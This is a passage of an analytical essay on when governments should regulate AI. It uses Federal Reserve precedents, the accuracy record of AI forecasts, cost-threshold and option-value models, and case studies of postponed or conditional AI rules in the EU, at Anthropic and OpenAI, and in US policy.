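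In September the committee voted unanimously to raise interest rates by 0.25 percentage points, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. It was the first rise since 2023. Irwin (2026) reports in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* that Warsh had hinted at the rise in August, when he said the Fed had work to do unless it was confident that inflation was coming down fast enough. His statement resembles a trigger, but it set no numerical threshold. President Trump had demanded lower rates, but 16 of 18 officials expected at least one more rise by the end of the year.

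The rate was still at that level in early December. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) for October 28 mentions tighter credit for some households and businesses, but inflation remained too high. By Kugler's estimate, the September rise will not have its full effect on prices until late 2027 or 2028. The rise responded to inflation that had been above target for more than five years, so it cannot show whether the Fed has become better at acting early.

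Warsh also announced that the committee will set interest rates at seven meetings in 2027 and probably six in 2028, down from eight, to leave time for discussing strategy. Setting rates less often could slightly lengthen the decision lag, although the Fed can call an emergency meeting, as it did in March 2020.

### Using these episodes for AI policy

In 2015 the Fed predicted inflation that did not come, and in 2021 it wrongly predicted that inflation would go away. An AI regulator who waits for observed harm will also have to predict whether the harm will go away. After the cyberattacks of summer 2026, for example, officials had to judge whether a few badly designed experiments had gone wrong or such attacks would become common. Waiting for more incidents is reasonable only if the attacks were probably isolated failures or the next one would do little damage.

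The Fed also drew too broad a lesson from its first error. Its estimate of maximum employment was wrong, and it could have corrected the estimate while keeping the option of acting on forecasts. Instead it gave up that option just before it needed it. A regulator who restricts a harmless AI model because of a misleading test could easily make the same mistake, demanding proof of harm in every later case instead of fixing the test.

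Lawmakers writing triggers for AI regulation can learn from the wording of the 2020 guidance. A rule that requires two conditions isn't triggered until the slower one is met, and if that condition has no numerical threshold, officials can keep disagreeing about whether it has been met. An escape clause is of little use if officials can ignore it without explaining why, though whether they would follow any rule about AI is a separate question.

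Two episodes are too few to establish whether acting early or waiting is the better policy in general. They are not even independent, because the Fed waited in 2021 partly as a result of what it had learned from 2015. They are also weak evidence of how much harm waiting to regulate AI would do. The Fed could make up for its late start with a powerful instrument it had used for decades, and the inflation was partly fading by itself, but an AI regulator might have neither advantage.

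## How accurate AI forecasts are and how accurate they need to be

The Fed could compare its inflation forecasts with new figures every month, and it still misjudged inflation in both 2015 and 2021. AI forecasters have a much shorter record to learn from, and most of it concerns what AI systems can do rather than the harm they cause. Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast capabilities would improve. Their forecasts of harm have a more mixed record, and almost nobody has scored them.

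### Forecasts of what AI can do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, held a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the risks they were asked about, such as AI and pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems went on to achieve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

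| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The participants did not underrate new technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they look, because they all depended on language models getting better and one mistake about the speed of progress could explain all four.

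Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the recent trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. A regulator with no better information should probably still start from the trend and ask for a reason to depart from it.

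The institute has since surveyed a standing panel of experts, whose forecasts have also been too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, meaning one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

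In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected the best AI model to solve 14 percent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that 33 percent was five problems out of 15, so the jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

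The panel's next miss came even faster. In spring 2026, when METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability stood at 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey had even closed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress. He didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between it and the old trend.

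A regulator who forecasts from an outdated trend can lose most of the benefit of forecasting. Suppose a harm doubles every 2.9 months, METR's doubling time for software tasks since 2024, but the forecaster uses the doubling time since 2019, which is 6.4 months. In the one-equation model, policy based on that forecast can control the harm only if the lag is shorter than about 5.6 months, compared with 4.2 months for policy that reacts to observed harm.

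Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. For example, they had predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on a test of fixing software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5 percent.

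### Forecasts that change faster than laws

The AI Futures Project's later forecasts show how quickly a careful estimate can move. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed and they felt somewhat more confident in them.

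Three months later, the group revised its forecasts sharply. The November forecast is for a harder milestone, AI that could replace the best human AI researchers. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent.

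The study is limited evidence for such a large revision. METR's central estimate was that scores on Anthropic's internal index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

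A government that began writing a law in August 2026 and needed a year to bring it into force would have expected to finish about 16 months before Kokotajlo's median date. Under the November forecast, the same law might come too late, because the revision was larger than that 16-month margin. Nobody knows yet which forecast is more accurate. Policymakers who use these forecasts need powers that take effect faster than the forecasts change.

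AI can at least make it cheap to update forecasts often. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs finished only 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The remaining gap was not statistically significant. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first, among the remaining challenges. Regulators need these forecasts most, because they have to know what will happen if they restrict a product and what will happen if they don't.

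### Forecasts of harm

Forecasters can underestimate how quickly AI will advance and overestimate how much people will misuse it, and they seem to have done both in biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters predicted when AI would match a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

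Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, then tested something closer to the harm. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with predictions from 77 forecasters.

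| Novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The figures amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now far out of date. But it shows that a model's high score on a virology test doesn't guarantee that a beginner can do the work with its help.

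Forecasts of an actual epidemic are much harder to check. In the institute's earlier survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. If one forecaster says 0.3 percent and another says 1.5 percent, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1.

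Some well-known warnings about AI proved exaggerated. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it for spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Before the 2024 elections, many people warned that deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale. Meta later reported that AI content on political and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Fact-checkers see only some of what circulates, but widespread, convincing deepfakes should have produced a higher figure.

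Kokotajlo's own record has a similar pattern. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write out their reasoning and then AI agents, but that most of its political and cultural predictions did not. Kokotajlo has conceded that AI propaganda grew less than he feared and that he was probably wrong about AI changing people's political views.

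Other harms came sooner or grew larger than officials had prepared for. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act mainly required chatbots to tell users they were talking to a machine. Within three years, two American teenagers had killed themselves after long relationships with companion chatbots. The Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated abuse videos rose from about a dozen to thousands in one year.

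The alarms and missed harms above don't establish that people generally exaggerate AI's harms, because they are a handful of cases that people remember for being dramatic. None of them came with a published probability that anyone could score. The laboratory trial did, but it measured novices' skill, not the number of attacks. Forecasters have also been right about some social effects. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

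Acting on a warning can be a good decision even if the warning turns out to be exaggerated. If forecasters give a harm a 10 percent chance, it should fail to appear nine times out of ten. The staged release of GPT-2 made some users wait nine months for the full model, but the delay may have been worthwhile because it gave time to see whether people would misuse the smaller versions.

### How likely the harm has to be

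Whether such a price is worth paying depends on what acting early and acting late would each cost. Suppose a government can restrict an AI product early or wait until the harm is plain. If it acts early and the harm would never have grown, it has paid a cost C for nothing. If it waits and the harm does grow, it suffers an extra loss L. Call the probability of the harm p. Acting early has the lower expected cost if p × L is more than (1 − p) × C, which means:

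p > C ÷ (C + L)

The extra loss depends on how much the harm grows before the late policy works. If H is the size of the harm when the government decides:

L = H × (2^(lag ÷ doubling time) − 1)

Let H be 1 and C be 5, so a needless restriction does five times as much damage as the harm so far. With a lag of 12 months and a doubling time of 12 months, the harm doubles once, L is 1, and acting early pays off only if the probability of harm is above 83 percent. With a lag of 24 months and a doubling time of 6 months, the harm doubles four times, L is 15, and the threshold falls to 25 percent. The last column of the table shows a less burdensome measure, such as a reporting duty, on the generous assumption that it prevents the same loss.

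| Doublings during the lag | Extra loss L | Threshold if C is 5 | Threshold if C is 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 83% | 9% |
| 2 | 3 | 63% | 3% |
| 3 | 7 | 42% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 15 | 25% | 0.7% |

The break-even calculation for reporting duties, in the case for acting on forecasts, counted the cost of a measure whether or not the forecast was right. The calculation here counts the cost of a restriction only when the forecast is wrong, because a government facing a real harm would eventually have to restrict the product anyway. Counting the cost in both cases would raise the threshold after four doublings from 25 to 33 percent.

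A probability forecast can therefore be quite rough and still be good enough. If the threshold for acting is 25 percent, a government should act whether its forecasters say 40 percent or 90 percent. Precision matters only near the threshold. The tournament's averages were about test scores, not harms, but if they had been probabilities of harm, a government with a threshold of 20 percent would have acted on the experts' 24.6 percent and not on the superforecasters' 9.7 percent.

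Errors about growth matter more. With a 24-month lag, the threshold is 42 percent if the harm doubles every eight months and 16 percent if it doubles every five. Not knowing the growth rate also strengthens the case for acting early. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be 4 or 12 months. The average growth rate is the same as for a doubling time of 6 months, but the average extra loss is 33 rather than 15, because fast growth adds far more harm than slow growth prevents. The threshold therefore falls from 25 percent to 13 percent.

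All these figures depend on some strong assumptions:

- The harm keeps doubling at the same rate throughout the lag. If it levels off, L is smaller and the threshold is higher.
- An early restriction prevents the whole extra loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold after four doublings rises from 25 percent to 40.
- A late restriction stops all further growth as soon as it takes effect. If it doesn't, waiting costs more.
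- L measures how much bigger the harm gets, and leaves out the damage people suffer each month in the meantime.
- Some harm already exists. If H is zero, L is also zero and the formula never favors acting. For a first biological attack, a government has to estimate the loss directly.
- The government cares only about average losses, so a small chance of a disaster counts no more than a certain loss of the same average size.

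The assumption that an early restriction works is especially doubtful for AI. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht notes that developers changed their methods more than once while the EU was working out its AI Act. A forecaster could correctly predict the level of risk but not the kind of system that would cause it. Leicht thinks nobody knows enough yet to write comprehensive AI regulation, but he supports transparency rules and doubts that governments can safely wait for visible effects.

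### The value of keeping options open

The threshold also assumes that the choice is final, but a government can often learn more and choose again. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, analyzes whether to develop a natural area when nobody can restore it afterwards. If people will learn more about the area's value later, preserving it now has an extra benefit, because they can still decide to develop it. Economists call this benefit option value, and it exists even if people are not averse to risk.

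Suppose a developer wants to publish an AI model's weights. Publication will bring a benefit of 10 if the model is harmless and a loss of 8 if it is dangerous, and the two are equally likely. Publishing now has an expected benefit of 1. If a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, the developer could publish only if it proved harmless, for an expected benefit of 5. Waiting is better unless the year's delay reduces that benefit by more than 4.

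Option value favors restraint here, because nobody can recall published weights. It can equally favor delaying regulation. If a restriction would make companies permanently abandon a line of research, or force hospitals to rebuild systems they could not easily change back, a government has a reason to learn more before imposing it. Both sides can therefore cite Arrow and Fisher, and the choice in each case depends on which mistake would be harder to undo.

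Waiting can also remove an option. A government that waits while a harm doubles four times may know much more by the end, but it can no longer deal with the harm while it is small.

### Learning from tests or from use

Two economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions mainly because they assume that people learn about harm in different ways. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be harmful, in which case some industries may be unable to stop using it. They conclude that society should adopt it gradually. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that people learn about the harm as time passes, however little they use the technology.

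Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that society learns about AI's harms only by using it. His model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. If AI is harmful, full adoption in the first period is certain to reveal the damage, while adoption at half the full rate has a one-half chance of revealing it. A planner who sees no damage becomes more confident that AI is safe.

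Gans finds that if society can reverse adoption, a planner should adopt AI fully even when the expected damage is somewhat larger than the benefit. The planner accepts a probable loss in the first period to learn whether AI is safe to use in the second. If adoption is irreversible, optimistic planners should slow down, but mildly pessimistic ones should still adopt a little in order to learn.

The table works this out for b = 1 and d = 4, with benefits and damage in the second period counting 90 percent as much as in the first. It shows how much of full adoption is best in the first period. The last column replaces learning from use with laboratory tests that have a 50 percent chance of finding the harm, which is Gans's simplified version of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. (Some formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft contain algebra slips, so these figures come directly from the payoffs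 he describes.)

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Learning from tests, irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The best policy ranges from full adoption to none, even with the same benefits, damage and probabilities. Where the last column shows zero, the planner still adopts fully in the second period if the tests find nothing.

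How much people can learn about an AI harm before release depends on the harm. AISI measures hacking ability on simulated networks, and Active Site ran its virus trial without releasing anything to the public. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits these risks fairly well, and early release would teach people little that tests could not. Gans points out that tests are less informative when the harm depends on how people change their behavior. For example, students might lose motivation when AI makes their work harder to assess, but they might also gain new ways of learning. It would similarly be hard to learn from a laboratory test how months of conversation with a companion chatbot affect a lonely teenager.

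Gans also finds that when adoption is reversible, preparing to limit the damage reduces the value of adopting early to learn, because there is less damage left to avoid.

His model assumes that damage does not grow between periods and that, in the reversible case, the planner can end adoption as soon as harm appears. It therefore leaves out the two things that make AI policy hard to time, which are growing damage and delay in stopping adoption. A company that can switch off a chatbot feature overnight is close to the reversible case. If only a new law can remove the feature, and the law takes two years, adoption is irreversible for those two years and the harm can keep growing.

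## Whether announced AI rules are kept

When a law is slow to take effect, a government can make up for some of the delay by announcing the requirements early. Companies can then change their products before the requirements apply, as bond investors adjusted in late 2021 before the Fed raised its rate. But companies will pay for these changes only if they expect the government to go through with the law. Governments and AI companies have now announced enough rules to allow a first check of whether they keep them, and both have postponed or dropped some important ones.

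### Europe's postponed deadline

The EU's AI Act set a separate starting date for each group of duties. The bans on certain uses took effect on time in February 2025, as did the duties for general-purpose models that August. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them six days before that date.

The European Commission gave mixed signals before it proposed a delay to the AI Act in November 2025. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, said the EU should not rule out postponing parts of it if technical standards were late, according to IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. On July 3, the chief executives of nearly 50 large European companies asked for a two-year pause, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported. A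 Commission spokesperson answered the next day that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into products from August 2028.

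The legislators postponed the rules mainly because public bodies had not finished preparing for them. Standards turn a general duty, such as keeping a system accurate, into technical steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the committee drafting the standards indicated that the full set might not be ready before December 2026. Many member states had also missed an August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. An industry representative quoted in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) said that the independent bodies that certify AI systems could not start work without those authorities. In the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies'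 costs too much.

The other reason for the delay was competitiveness. In EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council, which represents the member states, presented the law as a step "towards a more competitive European Union". Niestadt's briefing for the Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reports the Commission's estimate that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission made no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. In its own *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), it also argued that the effect on people's rights would stay the same because the requirements did. This ignores timing, since a duty that starts in December 2027 does not help someone whom a biased hiring system rejects early that year.

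Time inconsistency explains only part of this. In Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, the government could keep its promise but chooses not to. The EU would have had trouble enforcing the high-risk duties in August 2026 even if it had wanted to. But the Act set a date for companies without saying what would happen if standards were late, so the promise depended on a condition the law didn't state. Virkkunen's comments in June 2025 were a better guide to the outcome than the spokesperson's in July.

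The Commission first wanted to write the condition into the law. Under its proposal, the duties would have applied 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by fixed final dates at the latest. An association of small businesses liked this. The lobby group CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, wanted only fixed dates, and so did the Council and the Parliament. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that businesses would have faced an uncertain deadline because the Commission could have given its confirmation at any time. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the EU will face the same problem again if the standards are still missing in late 2027.

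### What companies learn from a postponement

Most companies had not prepared for the original deadline. Vienna.at's *New AI Rules* describes a survey by the information company CRIF and others in which 64 percent of businesses had done little or nothing, although 73 percent saw a high or very high need to change their AI systems. An earlier Deloitte survey of 500 managers in Germany found that 26 percent of companies had started preparing, according to Tech Monitor. Neither survey shows whether companies were waiting for a postponement or had put off the work for other reasons. The minority that prepared on time paid for the work at least a year earlier than they had to.

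A simple calculation shows how this might affect the next deadline. A company that waits saves some money if the government postpones again. If the deadline holds, it pays extra for rushed work and perhaps a fine. Preparing early is cheaper on average if:

chance that the deadline holds > saving from waiting ÷ (saving from waiting + extra cost of being late)

Suppose waiting saves the company €20,000 if the deadline is postponed and costs it an extra €10,000 if the deadline holds. The company should prepare if it thinks the deadline has more than a 67 percent chance of holding. If one postponement lowers its estimate of that chance from 90 to 50 percent, it will switch from preparing to waiting. If a larger fine raised the extra cost of being late to €30,000, the threshold would fall to 40 percent and the company would still prepare.

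The figures are hypothetical, but doubts about a deadline can be self-fulfilling. If many companies wait to prepare, thousands will be unready as the date approaches, which gives the government a good reason to postpone it again. Virkkunen said in June 2025 that talk of delay had already made companies less willing to engage with the process. The December 2027 date is probably more believable than the first one, since there has been more time to develop the standards and the legislators told the Commission to have them ready in time.

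The postponement also gives companies a reason to release systems early. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring system first sold in November 2027 can therefore stay exempt from rules that apply to a competitor's system first sold a month later. The exemption may also discourage improvements, because a significant design change ends it.

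In the same law, the EU moved quickly on a visible harm. After a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, the Council added a ban on "nudification" systems in March 2026. The ban was due to apply that December, less than nine months later. This was faster than any of the separate laws whose lags appear earlier, because legislators could attach the ban to a bill already in progress.

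### Company promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. That version required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

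Anthropic dropped that commitment when it updated the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the update the policy's most significant yet. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company writes of the industry-wide measures, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

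Anthropic's plans for itself can differ widely from its recommendations for the industry. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably stop even well-funded attackers from stealing or misusing such a model.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. First, if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Second, Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which safeguards will be enough, so the new policy calls for a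 strong argument that a model is safe. Outsiders will find it harder to tell when a company has broken this kind of rule.

Critics object mainly to the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that if Anthropic had always meant to follow the policy only if others did, it could have said so in 2023. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thinks it better to admit this than to break them silently later.

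The charge of time inconsistency fits Anthropic fairly well. Its promise to pause required little sacrifice in 2023, when its models were far from the thresholds, and it could have foreseen that rivals might not follow. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would make the world less safe. That depends on whether a pause by a leading company would slow the others or push governments to act, which nobody has been able to test.

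Anthropic has already come close to one of the new policy's thresholds, in a case where the old wording would have mattered. The threshold is AI progress at double the earlier rate, if AI's own contribution to research could plausibly account for much of the increase. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic to closer monitoring of its internal development, ambitious security research, and a published risk report with outside review, but not to stopping training.

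Other companies have made their safeguards conditional too. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

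Conditional promises can work if each company can see what the others are doing. Anthropic has made some promises that apply when it is confident that its competitors are following the same recommendations. But if every company waits for proof about the others, none of the promises takes effect. A law covering all the companies would solve this, and Anthropic thinks third-party oversight of all the leading developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations.

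California's SB 53 does a little to hold large AI developers to their announced rules. It requires them to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any major change within 30 days of making it. A company therefore can't quietly ignore its framework, though it can still weaken it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, while keeping its earlier framework as the foundation.

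### Fast decisions without published rules

The US government has mostly acted case by case. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine advanced AI models before release. The order created no licensing requirement, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that an executive order could not lawfully impose one without a statute authorizing it.

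Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department used an existing power, export controls, to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to both models and restored it on July 1.

Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not "become the long-term default". As Ramzanali and Lenhart note, informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

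The Commerce Department imposed and lifted its restriction in 19 days, while California took 23 months to respond to the danger of companion chatbots. If a harm doubles every few months, that difference could determine whether a response works. The Commerce restriction was also easy to reverse, which limited the damage a mistake could do.

The drawback was that without a published threshold, developers could not predict the requirements or prepare safeguards in advance. They could only ask officials what they wanted. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed the government's failure to hire experts beforehand. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) presents the two cases as confirmation of its writer's earlier prediction that the voluntary order would turn into compulsory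 approval.

A testing framework could have fixed this, but the administration kept it secret. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and was still refusing to release it in early November. The largest companies may know what it contains, but their customers, smaller developers and the courts do not, so outsiders cannot check whether the government treats similar models alike.

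The Commerce Department could act within days because Congress had given it power over exports years earlier, not because of secrecy. It could act just as quickly if it published the AI abilities that concern it and the safeguards it expects, and withheld only the test details that would help attackers or let developers train for the test.

### The White House accord

The administration's next step was closer to forward guidance. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

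The accord is easier to check than most voluntary promises because it sets dates, such as January 1 for companies to have an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the standards. If the standards are late, as they were in Europe, each auditor or the company being audited will have to decide what to check.

Kornbluh quotes the description of the accord as "morally binding" but is sceptical, because the industry has promised to police itself since an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. She also notes that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Under Liu's test, a government has responded to a problem only when an enforceable duty changes, a formal review begins, or money or other help arrives. Public statements alone do not count, so the accord is not yet a response by that test.

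The companies have some reason to comply. The government restricted their products in June without a new law, so the threat that it could do so again is believable, though nobody knows what exactly would provoke it.

### Have companies changed in advance?

Some companies have changed their conduct before any rule required it. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do so in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. The institute presents this as proof that the government does not need coercive powers. But the companies could equally have agreed because they expected regulation and wanted to influence it.

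OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is clearer evidence that companies respond to restrictions they expect. The government had just restricted a competitor, and OpenAI cooperated without waiting to be put under export controls itself. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats with minors, shortly before California's law took effect, may be another example.

Europe's high-risk duties are the main example of guidance failing. The law had been public for more than a year, yet most of the companies surveyed had barely started preparing. The difference may have much to do with how closely companies expect to be watched. A few large developers speak to officials constantly and know that officials are watching them. A medium-sized business that uses AI to sort job applications can reasonably expect no inspector to visit soon, especially while its country has not named one. None of this evidence separates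 the effect of an expected rule from the effects of lawsuits, bad publicity or a company's own concern about safety.

### What makes a promise believable

Central banks have several arrangements that help people believe their announcements. US AI policy has weak versions of some and lacks others.

| | Federal Reserve | US policy on advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Pays its costs from its own income; governors have 14-year terms | Testing center is part of the Commerce Department |
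| Published target | 2 percent inflation | None |
| Regular reporting | Minutes, rate projections and press conferences | Company reports and incident reports to some states; federal testing framework is secret |
| Outside check | Monthly price figures from other agencies | Outside auditors, due by December 31 |

Independence protects a central bank from politicians who want lower rates before an election. The Fed raised its rate in September 2026 although Trump had demanded cuts. The AI testing center has no such protection. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. In Europe, the AI Office that supervises general-purpose models is part of the Commission, which proposed delaying the AI Act's dates. That change took eight months and an ordinary vote, whereas the European Central Bank's independence is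 in the EU treaties, which the member states can change only unanimously.

Independence would help an AI regulator less than it helps a central bank, because there is no agreed measure of AI risk. Anyone can compare inflation with the target to see whether an independent bank is doing its job, but an independent AI regulator could be too lax or too strict for years before outsiders could prove it. The central bank's arrangements also don't guarantee good policy. The Fed had all of them in 2021 and still followed its own guidance for too long.

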